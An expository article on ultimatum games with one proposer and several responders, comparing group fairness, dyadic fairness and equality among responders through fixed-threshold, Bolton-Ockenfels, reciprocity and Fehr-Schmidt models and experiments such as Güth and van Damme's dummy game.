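# Group fairness and dyadic fairness in ultimatum games with one proposer and several responders

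## The game with several responders and the kinds of fairness in it

The ultimatum game is a single-round bargaining game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, the pie, and another, the responder, accepts or rejects the suggestion. If the responder accepts, both receive the shares the proposer named; otherwise, both receive nothing. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on the game in 1982, and economists and psychologists have run thousands since. The game appeals to researchers because a responder who rejects a low offer gives up real money to do so.

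The original ultimatum game has one responder. With several, the proposer can treat one well and another badly. For example, an employer can win over senior staff with a good pay deal and give juniors a poor one. Whether this is fair depends on which people are compared. The employer's chance of getting the deal accepted also depends on whose agreement is needed.

### Two players

The proposer divides a pie of size 1, offering the responder a share *y* and keeping 1 − *y*. The simplest way to describe a responder is by an acceptance threshold, the smallest share that the responder will accept. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) uses this description.

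Almost any division can be a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose the responder's threshold is 0.5 and the proposer offers 0.5. A lower offer would earn the proposer nothing, a higher one would waste money, and the responder has no reason to change. The same reasoning works for a threshold of 0.1 or 0.9. Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* that every distribution of the pie is therefore a possible equilibrium outcome.

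Many of these equilibria rest on a threat that a selfish responder would not carry out. Reinhard Selten's notion of a subgame perfect equilibrium excludes them by requiring each player's plan to be the best one at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Such an equilibrium can be found by backward induction, starting from the last move. A responder who cares only about money compares *y* with zero and accepts any positive offer. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest positive amount. With a pie of 12 indivisible units, the proposer keeps 11 and the responder gets 1. An offer of zero leaves the responder indifferent, so there is a second equilibrium in which the proposer keeps all 12 and the responder accepts, as Krakovská, Hanel and Broom (2025) explain in *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*.

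People do not play the selfish solution in experiments. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, inexperienced proposers in the 1982 experiment offered 37% of the pie on average, and 7 of 21 offered exactly half. When the experimenters repeated the game a week later, the mean offer fell to 32%, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. Later work found somewhat higher averages. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16%. Tisserand, in *Ultimatum game*, found a weighted mean of 42.3% from 97 observations. Players do not move toward the selfish solution with practice either. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment of 100 rounds, with changing partners, in which proposers soon settled on offering an equal share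 and responders on demanding one.

The surveys agree that responders nearly always accept offers of 40 to 50% of the pie, but they agree less about low offers. Güth and Kocher report that acceptance falls quickly towards zero below 20%, while Krakovská and colleagues give a rejection probability of about one half in that range. They probably disagree partly because populations differ. In CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, 65% of American students would accept a fifth of the pie, compared with 10% of Kenyan farmers. Some experimenters also use the strategy method, in which responders state in advance which of all possible offers they would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders were less willing to accept, and proposers more generous, under this method.

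These rejections make proposers' offers harder to interpret. A proposer who cares only about money but expects rejections should choose the offer with the highest expected earnings, which are the share kept multiplied by the chance of acceptance. Among the farmers, a proposer who offered half was certain to earn 50% of the pie. One who offered 30% kept 70% with probability 0.52, or about 36% on average. An offer of 40% was the most profitable. (The chapter gives two figures for its acceptance rate, 89% and 96%, which put expected earnings at 53% or 58%, both higher than from offering half.) For the students, the most profitable offer was 30%, with expected earnings of 59.5%. In each group the most common offer was also the most profitable. A generous offer is therefore not enough to show whether the proposer has a taste for fairness or has made a shrewd guess about the responder.

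The equal split is also partly due to how experimenters hand out the money. In the mid-1980s, Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, and proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did. Hardly anyone then split the pie equally, and offers clustered around a third. People seem to expect equal shares when nobody has earned more than anyone else, so "favouritism" below means offering one responder more than another who has contributed the same.

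Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe list explanations for why responders reject offers, including spite, reciprocity, anger, frustration and inequity aversion, which is a dislike of differences between one's own payoff and other people's. These explanations are hard to distinguish in a two-player game, partly because the responder has only one other person to compare with. Adding a second responder gives each responder another person to compare with and lets the proposer choose whom to please.

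### Versions with several responders

Researchers have designed many ultimatum games with several responders. Results from one often do not hold in another because the rules differ in ways that are easy to miss.

The offer may be uniform or targeted. In the model of *Evolution of collective fairness in complex networks through degree-based role assignment* (2021), a proposer in a group of *N* players offers a total of *p*, keeps 1 − *p*, and each of the *N* − 1 responders gets *p*/(*N* − 1), so the proposer cannot favour one responder over another. Takesue, Ozawa and Morikawa (2016), in *Evolution of favoritism and group fairness in a co-evolving three-person ultimatum game*, observed that earlier evolutionary models with several responders had worked this way, and let the proposer make a separate offer to each of two responders. In an experiment by Veronika Grimm, an economist at Erlangen-Nuremberg,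 the proposer could treat two groups differently but had to treat members of the same group alike.

The acceptance rule sets how many responders must accept for the proposal to take effect. A unanimity rule requires all of them to accept, while a single-acceptance rule requires only one. Under the single-acceptance rule in the game of Takesue and colleagues, a responder who rejects the proposal still receives the offered share if the other responder accepts. By contrast, in a competition game, such as one of those in Halko and Seppälä's *Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2006), the proposer names one division for two people, and only one accepting responder receives anything, chosen at random if both accept.

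A refusal may also help or harm the other responder. Riedl and Výrašteková (2002), in *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, varied this effect across three treatments. Suppose the proposer has a pie of 12 and offers 4 to responder A and 2 to responder B, and A rejects while B accepts. A and the proposer get nothing in any of the treatments. B also gets nothing in one treatment, keeps the 2 in another, and in the last collects A's share as well, ending up with 6. What A and the proposer lose is the same in each treatment, so any change in A's behaviour must be related to what happens to B.

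Information matters because responders cannot react to offers they do not see. In a 1995 experiment summarised by Riedl and Výrašteková, Marc Knez and Colin Camerer had one proposer play two ultimatum games at once with different responders, and varied whether each responder learned of the offer to the other. One of the recipients may also be a dummy player, who can receive a share but cannot accept or reject the proposal. Güth and Eric van Damme ran such a game in 1998, in which the active responder sometimes saw the whole division and sometimes only one share of it. Both proposers and responders showed little concern for the dummy.

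| Version | Offers | Consent needed | If one responder refuses, the other responder ... | What responders see | Dummy player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group vote | Uniform | A set fraction of the responders | gets the share if enough others accept, otherwise nothing | The common offer | No |
| Single acceptance | Targeted | One of two | gets the share by accepting | Own offer (all that the model's responders use) | No |
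| Unanimity | Targeted | Both | gets nothing | The whole division | No |
| Partial agreement | Targeted | Both, for the proposer to earn anything | keeps the share by accepting | The whole division | No |
| Transfer | Targeted | Both, for the proposer to earn anything | collects both responders' shares by accepting | The whole division | No |
| Competition | One offer, which only one responder collects | One of two | collects for certain by accepting | The common offer | No |
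| Parallel games | Targeted, as two separate deals | Each responder, for his or her own deal | is unaffected | Own offer only, or both offers | No |
| Dummy game | Targeted | The one active responder | (a dummy here) gets nothing | The whole division, or one share of it | Yes |

### Why the selfish prediction hardly moves

In the basic versions, a failed proposal leaves everyone with nothing. Suppose at least *M* of the *n* responders must accept, and a selfish responder is offered a positive amount *x*. This responder's vote changes the outcome only if exactly *M* − 1 of the others accept, in which case accepting brings *x* and rejecting brings zero. Otherwise, both votes bring the same amount. Accepting is therefore never worse than rejecting and is sometimes better, for any *M* from 1 to *n*.

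Foreseeing this, the proposer gives the smallest unit to as many responders as the rule requires and nothing to the others. With 12 units, two responders and the proposer's share listed first, the split is (10,1,1) under unanimity and (11,1,0) under single acceptance. If the smallest unit is a cent, the proposer keeps almost the entire pie under either rule, as in the two-player game. The splits still differ by one unit because, under single acceptance, a selfish proposer has no reason to give the second responder anything.

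When responders vote at the same moment under unanimity, mutual rejection is stable even if the offer is good, because a responder who expects the other to reject loses nothing by rejecting too. Subgame perfection does not rule this out by itself. Halko and Seppälä avoid this outcome by analysing the responders as if they moved in turn. The last one to move accepts, because accepting never pays less than rejecting, and the one before foresees this and accepts as well. Riedl and Výrašteková instead assume that each responder thinks the other will accept with some probability *q* strictly between 0 and 1. Accepting an offer of *x* is then worth *qx* on average, which is more than the zero from rejecting.

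The prediction also holds in the partial-agreement and transfer versions, because accepting raises a responder's earnings by exactly his or her own share, whatever the other responder does. It fails when responders receive a payment for refusing, as in Knez and Camerer's game, where a selfish responder should turn down any offer smaller than that payment.

Real players respond to the rules far more than selfish players should. Halko and Seppälä had a very small sample of 18 Helsinki students divide 12 euros under competition, unanimity and partial agreement. Both offers and acceptances changed with the rule, although the equilibrium did not. CORE Econ reports a larger experiment on competition, in which the average accepted offer fell from 43% of the pie with one responder to 26% with two. Such comparisons are useful because the selfish prediction stays the same across versions, so a change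 in behaviour cannot be explained by the equilibrium among players who are all selfish and know that the others are too. It could still be explained by a selfish proposer's estimate of how less selfish responders will vote.

### Three standards of fairness

In the two-player game, the equal split is the obvious standard, and Güth and Kocher define it as the fair one. Riedl and Výrašteková remark that the norm may be less obvious with three or more players. There are at least three things one might want to be equal.

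Dyadic fairness is how evenly the proposer and one responder share, whatever the others receive. A game with two responders therefore has two values of dyadic fairness, which can differ. Equality among responders is how evenly the proposer treats the responders, whatever the proposer keeps. Group fairness is equality across all players, including the proposer.

The table shows four ways to divide 12 units among a proposer and two responders, A and B. For each standard of fairness, it gives the gap between the shares being compared, so zero means perfect equality. For group fairness, it gives the sum of the gaps for all three pairs of players.

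| Split (proposer, A, B) | Gap between proposer and A | Gap between proposer and B | Gap between A and B | Sum of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4,4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (6,6,0) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| (6,3,3) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| (8,2,2) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

Only (4,4,4) passes every test. If the proposer's share equals each responder's, the responders' shares must also be equal, so perfect dyadic fairness in every pair is the same as perfect group fairness.

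The split (6,6,0) gives the proposer and A equal shares, which would be the standard fair outcome in a two-player game, but it gives B nothing. This is in-group fairness, an even split within a smaller group that leaves the remaining players with nothing. It is also favouritism if B has contributed as much as A. Under a single-acceptance rule, A's vote alone would be enough to pass the split.

In the split (8,2,2), the responders have no grounds to envy each other, since each gets 2. But the proposer gets four times as much as either of them, so the division is unfair in every pair that includes the proposer. A uniform offer guarantees equality among responders but doesn't prevent this exploitation. The split (6,3,3) is a milder case, in which the proposer gets twice as much as each responder.

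By the sum of the gaps, (6,6,0) and (8,2,2) are equally far from group fairness. The tie does not depend on that particular measure. In (6,6,0) two players stand 2 units above the equal share of 4 and one stands 4 below it; in (8,2,2) one stands 4 above and two stand 2 below. The distances are the same with the signs reversed, and the variance of the two splits is therefore also identical. A single index of inequality can thus fail to separate a proposer who exploits everybody from a proposer who shares with a favourite and abandons the other player. One has to ask who is short of whom. (Someone who cares most about the worst-off player would prefer (8,2,2), where the smallest share is 2 and not zero.)

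The responders' reactions should also differ if they care about more than money. A, who gets 6 in the lopsided split, has no complaint against the proposer. The two-player game cannot show whether A would still reject the split on B's behalf, or whether B would reject a decent offer because A's was better.

### Two meanings of half

"Half the pie" is unambiguous with one responder, but with several it can mean half for the responders together or an equal share for every player, including the proposer. The more responders there are, the more their combined share differs between these two divisions.

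In the notation of the uniform-offer game, the responders together get half the pie when *p* = 1/2. Each responder then gets 1/(2(*N* − 1)) of the pie, and the proposer gets *N* − 1 times as much as any one of them. Equal shares for all players require *p* = (*N* − 1)/*N*. The two values of *p* are the same for two players. For three players dividing a pie of 12, half for the responders gives (6,3,3), while equal shares give (4,4,4). With five responders, half for the group leaves each of them 10% of the pie and the proposer 50%, whereas equal shares require the proposer to give up five sixths.

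The Helsinki experiment shows how easily group fairness and dyadic fairness can be confused. Halko and Seppälä describe the proposals under unanimity as close to equal division. The most common offer to a responder was 3 euros out of 12, and the mean was 2.64. Together, the two responders were offered 5.28 euros on average, or 44% of the pie, which looks close to half. But the proposers kept an average of 6.72 euros for themselves, about two and a half times what they offered each responder.

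Rejection thresholds from the two-player game also need care when applied to larger groups. With a single responder, an offer below 20% of the pie is poor, and many people reject it. In a group of six, an equal split gives each player 16.7%, so a responder with a fixed threshold of 20% would reject it. Any theory in which responders hold out for a minimum share therefore has to specify whether that minimum shrinks as the number of players grows.

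## First view: a responder judges only how he or she is treated

In a game with more than two players, a responder could ignore how the proposer treats everyone else and consider only his or her own offer, the size of the pie and perhaps the proposer's motives. If most people behave this way, an observer can predict a responder's vote in a three-player game with little or no information about the third player's share.

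It is reasonable to expect responders to judge only their own treatment, because they pay for a rejection with their own money, and people are probably more willing to pay to resist their own mistreatment than to correct someone else's. In many real negotiations, people also know only the offer made to them. And if the same account of how people judge offers holds in every version of the game, the findings from thousands of two-player experiments also apply to groups.

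In economists' versions of this view, a responder applies a fixed acceptance threshold, cares about his or her own share of the total, or responds to the proposer's kindness or unkindness. None of these versions includes a comparison between responders. They differ in which offers count as low once a third player joins.

### Fixed thresholds

Ochs and Roth (1989) found similar patterns of rejections and counterproposals across several bargaining experiments, and suggested that bargainers care about something besides money. Riedl and Výrašteková adapted this idea to their games with two responders. They assumed that a responder who accepts an offer gives up something worth a fixed amount *u*, which might be the satisfaction of refusing a bad deal. Under unanimity, the responder accepts any offer of at least *u* and rejects anything lower. With a pie of 12 and *u* = 3, responder A accepts (9,3,0),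 (6,3,3) and (3,3,6), because each gives A 3.

The threshold can still depend on what happens after a refusal. In the transfer version, a refused share goes to the other responder, so two responders who both refuse collect each other's shares. Refusing therefore brings *u* only if the other responder accepts, which has probability *q*, and the threshold falls to *q* × *u*. With *u* = 3 and *q* = 2/3, the responder accepts any offer of 2 or more, whatever the proposer offers the other responder.

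A threshold can be a sum of money or a percentage of the pie, and Croson, in *Information in Ultimatum Games*, tested the two separately. They are equivalent for a pie of fixed size but differ when the pie grows, since 2 dollars is 20% of 10 dollars but only 2% of 100 dollars. Neither kind of threshold falls as the group grows, so a responder who insists on 20% would still reject an equal split among six people, which gives each about 17%.

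### One's own share of the total

The economists Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a standard that adjusts to the number of players. Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, assumed that people care about the money they receive and about how their share compares with an equal one. (The initials stand for equity, reciprocity and competition.) Kagel and Wolfe (2000), in *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games*, set out the formula. A player who receives *y* has the utility

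*U* = *v*(*y*, *σ*), with *σ* = *y*/*c* if *c* > 0 and *σ* = 1/*n* if *c* = 0,

where *c* is the total that all *n* players receive. For a given share, more money never makes the player worse off. For a given amount of money, the player is happiest with a share of exactly 1/*n*, and each further step away from it hurts more than the last.

The definition sets each player's share at 1/*n* when a rejection leaves everyone with nothing. A responder therefore compares the value of accepting, *v*(*y*, *y*/*c*), with the value of rejecting, *v*(0, 1/*n*), which gives up the money but restores equal shares.

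The reference share is one half with two players (*n* = 2) and one third with three. An offer of a third of the pie is well below that share in the two-player game, so some responders will reject it. In the three-player game, the same offer equals the reference share. A responder who accepts it gains money without giving up any equality, so nobody should refuse.

Lower offers should also become more acceptable. Bolton and Ockenfels do not commit themselves to one form of *v*, but a simple function that meets their conditions, for a pie of size 1, is

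*U* = *y* − *b*(*σ* − 1/*n*)².

Rejecting gives a utility of zero, so the responder accepts whenever the offer is worth at least as much as the loss from inequality. Suppose *b* = 20/9. In the two-player game, this responder's threshold is 20% of the pie, because the loss at that point is 20/9 × 0.3² = 0.2. The same person's threshold drops to about 11% with three players and about 4% with six, so he or she now accepts an equal split among six, which gives each player about 17%.

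The third player's share does not affect a responder's utility, because the formula contains only the responder's own money and own share of the total. Responder A receives 3 units, a quarter of the pie, in each of the splits (9,3,0), (6,3,3) and (3,3,6). A is therefore indifferent between them, even though the proposer gets three times as much as A in the first and the other recipient gets twice as much as A in the last. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's rival model of inequity aversion, by contrast, players compare themselves with each of the others separately.

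Strictly speaking, Bolton and Ockenfels's responder does not care about dyadic fairness. The responder compares his or her own share with the average share, regardless of how the rest is divided. In the split (8,4,0), A has the reference share of one third and no complaint, although the proposer has twice as much. The standard still concerns only the responder's own share, so a responder of this kind would never reject an offer on another player's behalf.

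The prediction depends on a rejection leaving everybody with nothing. If another player keeps some money after a rejection, the responder who refused has a zero share of a positive total, which is far from equal. Refusing should then be less attractive, and Kagel and Wolfe used this to test the model.

### Kindness and unkindness

Explanations based on thresholds or shares of the total leave out how an offer came about. In *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014), Eric van Damme points out that a responder is more likely to accept a split of (9,1) if chance produced it, or if the rules left the proposer no better option. The money and the shares are the same in each case, but the proposer's intentions differ.

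Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993) built a model on the observation that people like to help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them. In the model, whether an action is kind depends on what the person taking it expected it to lead to and on what else he or she could have done. The model covered two players choosing at the same time. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (2004) extended it to games in which people move in turn, and to any number of players.

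They define kindness pair by pair. The kindness of player *i* to player *j* is the money *i* expects *j* to end up with, minus a benchmark. The benchmark is the midpoint between the most and the least that *i* could have given *j*, leaving out choices that only waste money. Each player then maximises

own money + the sum, over every other player *j*, of *s*ⱼ × (own kindness to *j*) × (*j*'s perceived kindness to oneself),

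where *s*ⱼ ≥ 0 measures how much the player cares about reciprocating towards *j*. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so hurting someone unkind adds to utility. The weights can differ from person to person. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger give the example of a worker who reciprocates towards the employer but not towards an unemployed outsider.

They applied the model to the two-player ultimatum game in their part of the retrospective. With a pie of 12, the proposer can give the responder anything from 0 to 12, so the benchmark is 6. Suppose *s* = 0.1 and the proposer offers 2, expecting the responder to accept. The proposer's kindness is 2 − 6 = −4. Rejecting would cost the proposer 10, so the responder's kindness in rejecting is −10. Revenge is therefore worth 0.1 × 10 × 4 = 4, more than the 2 units on offer, and the responder rejects. If the offer is 3, revenge is worth 0.1 ×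 9 × 3 = 2.7, less than the offer, and the responder accepts.

The same offer can lead to agreement or to conflict, depending on what the proposer and responder expect of each other. If the proposer offers 3 while expecting a refusal, he or she intends the responder to get nothing, so the kindness of the offer is −6. Revenge is then worth 0.1 × 9 × 6 = 5.4, and the responder refuses. This dependence on expectations makes the model hard to test with offers and votes alone.

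Sally Blount's 1995 experiment varied who made the offer. Subjects accepted lower offers from a random device than from a proposer with a stake in the outcome, as we would expect if responders react to intentions. But the results for offers from a disinterested third party depended on how Blount collected the responders' decisions. Some economists also interpret the evidence as showing a concern for fair procedures rather than a desire for revenge.

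A dummy player makes no choices, so the most and the least that he or she could give the responder are the same amount. The dummy's kindness to the responder is therefore zero, and that part of the sum vanishes whatever its weight. A purely reciprocal responder neither protects the dummy nor resents him or her. The dummy's share matters only because it reduces what the proposer keeps, which leaves less for the responder to destroy by rejecting. Much the same holds for a second responder under unanimity. If A expects B to accept, B's acceptance is neither kind nor unkind to A, because refusing would only have wasted the pie.

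In the dummy game, the benchmark stays at half the pie, whereas Bolton and Ockenfels's reference share falls to a third. The proposer could still give the whole pie to the one responder, so the midpoint does not change. A reciprocal responder should find an offer of one third almost as insulting in the dummy game as in the two-player game. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger say, however, that they have no deep reason for choosing the midpoint over another intermediate value.

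### Güth and van Damme's dummy

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Güth and van Damme's 1998 dummy game. The proposer divided 120 points and had to give the responder and the dummy at least 5 each. The working-paper version, *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, describes three information conditions, in which the responder saw the whole division, only his or her own share, or only the dummy's share. Everyone knew which condition applied.

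The subjects were 216 undergraduates at Tilburg University. Some groups played under all three conditions in turn, while others played under only one. The table shows the typical shares, and the number of rejections in the groups that played under all three conditions.

| What the responder saw | Responder's average share | Dummy's average share | Rejections in 108 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole division | Close to 40 | Near 10 | 1 |
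| Own share only | About 40 | Close to the minimum of 5 by the last rounds | 3 |
| Dummy's share only | Very little, and less than the dummy's | More than the responder's | 18 |

When the responder saw all three shares, the proposer typically kept about 70 of the 120 points, gave the responder about 40 and gave the dummy about 10. Hiding the dummy's share from the responder roughly halved that share and hardly affected the responder's. Hiding the responder's own share was much worse for the responder. Proposers then gave the dummy more than the responder, presumably to look generous.

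The responders did not use rejections to protect the dummy. They accepted 107 of the 108 divisions that they could see in full, although the dummy usually got very little. Güth and van Damme could not attribute any rejection to a low share for the dummy. Most rejections came when responders could see only the dummy's share, and these seem to reflect guesses about their own shares rather than concern for the dummy. Responders rejected both low and high amounts. A very low amount suggested a greedy proposer, and a high one suggested a proposer who was only pretending to be generous.

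There were a few more rejections in the groups that stayed in one condition (17 in 216 plays), with no clear pattern across the conditions. Overall, responders rejected 39 of 540 proposals, or 7%.

Bolton and Ockenfels analysed this game with their own model in *Strategy and Equity* (1998). According to Kagel and Wolfe, Bolton and Ockenfels saw strong support for the model in the finding that responders never rejected an offer of a third or more. In two-player games, people often reject offers below 40%. A reference share that falls from one half to one third would explain the difference.

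The fixed benchmark in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model does less well. Suppose a responder with *s* = 0.03 is offered 40 of 120 points, 20 below the benchmark. In a two-player game, the proposer would keep 80, so revenge is worth 0.03 × 80 × 20 = 48. That is more than the offer, so the responder rejects. In the dummy game, with 70 for the proposer and 10 for the dummy, revenge is worth 0.03 × 70 × 20 = 42, which is still more than the offer. People who reject a third of the points in the two-player game should therefore usually reject it in the dummy game too, but they did not. Lowering the benchmark to a third would fix the model. The comparison is also between separate experiments with different subjects, so it is only modest evidence against reciprocity.

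Another reason for caution about the missing rejections is that refusing on the dummy's behalf punishes the proposer without helping the dummy. The responder gives up about 40 points, and the dummy loses his or her 10 points too. Someone who cared about the dummy's welfare might well accept for that reason. The experiment therefore shows that responders would not give up points to punish the proposer's neglect of the dummy, but it is less informative about whether they minded the neglect.

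Proposers seem to have thought that some responders might mind if the dummy received little. They gave the dummy around 10 points when the responder could see the amount and nearer 5 when the responder could not. They probably gave up this small extra amount to avoid being rejected over the dummy's share, though such rejections almost never happened.

Looking back on the experiment in 2014, Bolton and Ockenfels concluded that the people most likely to fight an unfair distribution are those whose own standing it lowers most. The same experiment convinced Van Damme, however, that behaviour depends on context, and he thought economists were still far from a satisfactory model of human motivation.

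### Beyond one group of students

The Tilburg subjects were mostly economics students, who may be unusually hard-headed. Güth, Schmidt and Sutter (2007), in *Bargaining Outside the Lab*, ran the three-person game through a newspaper to reach a wider public. *Interregional diversity of fairness concerns* (Goerg, Güth and colleagues, 2007) reports that behaviour in the newspaper study varied substantially with whether people took part by mail, fax or internet. It also cites the study as evidence that students behave to some extent like other people of their age, which makes the students' results more credible for young adults. The exact size of the shares calls for caution, since the way people send in their answers can alter it.

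Goerg and colleagues ran a dummy game with students in three German cities. The pie was 120 with probability 0.75 and 80 otherwise, and only the proposer learned which. Responders saw their own share and the dummy's, so they could compare the two exactly but had to guess how much the proposer was keeping.

In one treatment all three players were in Jena, and in the other one player was in each of Berlin, Bonn and Jena. All players knew where the others were. Proposers' selfishness varied with the players' locations, but responders' decisions did not. If responders had been voting to protect the dummy, they might have done so more readily for a student at their own university. The result is consistent with responders thinking mainly about their own offer, but also with their caring equally about every dummy.

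### A dummy is not a second responder

The main objection to all this evidence is that a dummy differs from a second responder in ways that could matter. The proposer needs nothing from the dummy, and the responder may regard him or her as a bystander. A responder who gets more than a dummy can point to an obvious difference in power. Two responders have the same role and the same kind of vote, so if one gets 5 and the other 2, the second can ask what the first did to deserve more.

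Güth and van Damme's results are also one-sided. Bolton and Ockenfels's model rules out both pity for someone worse off and envy of someone better off, but the dummy game mainly tested pity. When responders saw the whole division, they usually had far more than the dummy, about 40 points against 10. Güth and van Damme found no pity strong enough to make responders give up their own points, but responders had little opportunity to show envy. Envy is probably the stronger reason to reject, because it concerns the responder's own position.

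The outcome may be the same even if the neglected player could have had a vote. Riedl and Výrašteková describe an experiment by Akira Okada and Arno Riedl in which the proposer could choose to bargain with only one of two responders. Proposers readily excluded one when it was profitable, and the remaining responder did not punish them for it. But the excluded player had no vote in the bargaining that followed, so he or she was rather like a dummy created by the proposer.

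The better test is a game like that of Riedl and Výrašteková, in which both responders vote on a division that they can see in full. The experimenters used the strategy method to see how each responder would treat the same personal offer when the offer to the other responder varied. About half of the responders applied a threshold to their own share and ignored the other responder's, as this view predicts, while the other half took the other's share into account.

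## Second view: responders compare themselves with one another

Salary negotiations help explain why some of Riedl and Výrašteková's responders looked beyond their own offers. A new employee rarely knows how much the employer will earn from their work, but often has a good idea of what colleagues earn. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) observe in *Social Comparisons in Ultimatum Bargaining* that people negotiating a salary typically compare it with the wages of similar employees rather than the employer's surplus.

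A gap between two responders' offers is also harder to justify than the proposer's larger share, because the responders have the same role and the proposer has a different one.

Studies outside the ultimatum game also suggest that people compare themselves with others. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) cites a study of roughly 10,000 British workers by Andrew Clark and Andrew Oswald, who calculated what people with similar characteristics would typically earn. The higher this comparison income, the less satisfied workers were with their jobs, other things being equal. In a 1989 study by George Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Max Bazerman, people strongly disliked earning less than a comparison person, and many also disliked earning more, though less intensely.

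### Comparing everyone with everyone

Fehr and Schmidt turned these findings into a formula for any number of players. If player *i* receives *x*ᵢ in a game with *n* players, his or her utility is

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *a*/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − *b*/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over all the other players *j*. The weight *a* is the cost of being behind, and *b* is the cost of being ahead. Dividing by *n* − 1 stops inequality from counting for more simply because the group is larger.

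Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is at least zero, below 1 and no larger than *a*. In a two-player game, someone with *b* = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With *b* = 1, they would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which seems implausible. Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on *a*. A player with *a* = 4 would give up a dollar to make someone who is better off lose 1.25 dollars.

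In the two-player ultimatum game, a responder accepts any share above *a*/(1 + 2*a*), which is one third of the pie when *a* = 1.

Now add a second responder and a unanimity rule, so that a rejection leaves everyone with nothing and a utility of zero. Suppose responder *i* gets no more than the proposer and no more than the other responder, *j*. The two gaps are *x*ₚ − *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, where *x*ₚ is the proposer's share. They add up to *x*ₚ + *x*ⱼ − 2*x*ᵢ. Because the three shares sum to 1, this total equals 1 − 3*x*ᵢ, and the utility of accepting is

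*x*ᵢ − (*a*/2)(1 − 3*x*ᵢ).

It is positive when *x*ᵢ > *a*/(2 + 3*a*). With *a* = 1, the threshold is 20%. The threshold does not depend on how the proposer divides the rest with *j*, because every unit *j* gains is a unit the proposer loses, and *i* minds both gaps equally.

The other responder's share does matter when *i* gets more than *j* but still no more than the proposer. Accepting is then worth

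*x*ᵢ − (*a*/2)(*x*ₚ − *x*ᵢ) − (*b*/2)(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ).

Replacing *x*ₚ with 1 − *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ gives the condition

*x*ᵢ > (*a* − (*a* + *b*)*x*ⱼ)/(2 + 2*a* − *b*).

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the threshold is 28.6% if *j* gets nothing, 24.3% if *j* gets a tenth of the pie, and 20% if *j* gets a fifth or more.

The table applies these weights to a pie of 12, with responder A in the position of *i* and B in that of *j*.

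| Split (proposer, A, B) | A's money | A's loss from being behind | A's loss from being ahead | A's utility | A's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4,4) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Accept |
| (6,3,3) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Accept |
| (3,3,6) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Accept |
| (9,3,0) | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.75 | Reject |
| (8,2,2) | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | Reject |
| (6,2,4) | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | Reject |
| (6,6,0) | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | Accept |

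A gets 3 units in (6,3,3), (3,3,6) and (9,3,0). A responder with a fixed threshold, or one who behaves as in Bolton and Ockenfels's model, would treat all three alike. The model here predicts that A accepts the first two and rejects the last.

A rejects (9,3,0) mostly out of resentment of the proposer, though the rejection looks like solidarity with B. A's utility is 2.25 lower than under (6,3,3). Of this, 1.5 comes from being further behind the proposer and only 0.75 from being ahead of B. Even a responder with *b* = 0, who doesn't mind being ahead, has a higher threshold when B gets less. So when people reject an offer that gives another responder little, an experimenter can't assume that they care about that responder.

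A also slightly prefers (6,6,0) to the equal split. A would prefer the equal split only if *b* were above two thirds, so a responder who moderately dislikes being ahead still welcomes favouritism.

The results of Güth and van Damme's dummy game are also compatible with this model. A responder who gets 40 of 120 points, with 70 for the proposer and 10 for the dummy, has a utility of 40 − 15*a* − 15*b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 that is 17.5, so the responder accepts. A person with *a* slightly above 1 would refuse a third of the pie in the two-player game but accept it here. The low number of rejections in that experiment is therefore not evidence against comparisons between recipients.

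### Why envy of the other responder cancels out

Under unanimity, Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that A's threshold falls or stays the same as B's share rises, as long as the proposer keeps at least as much as A. One would instead expect a theory of social comparison to predict that A becomes more demanding when B gets a better offer.

The reason is that the proposer and B draw on the same pie. A better offer to B makes A more envious of B and less envious of the proposer. For A's threshold to rise, a unit in B's hands must bother A more than a unit in the proposer's. Riedl and Výrašteková wrote down a simple model that allows this, in which a responder's utility is

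*x*ᵢ − *kx*ₚ − *mx*ⱼ,

with *k* measuring spite against the proposer and *m* spite against the other responder. Under unanimity, the threshold is (*k* + (*m* − *k*)*x*ⱼ)/(1 + *k*), which rises with *x*ⱼ only if *m* is larger than *k*. With *k* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.5, it climbs from 16.7% when the other responder gets nothing to 26.7% when he or she gets 40% of the pie.

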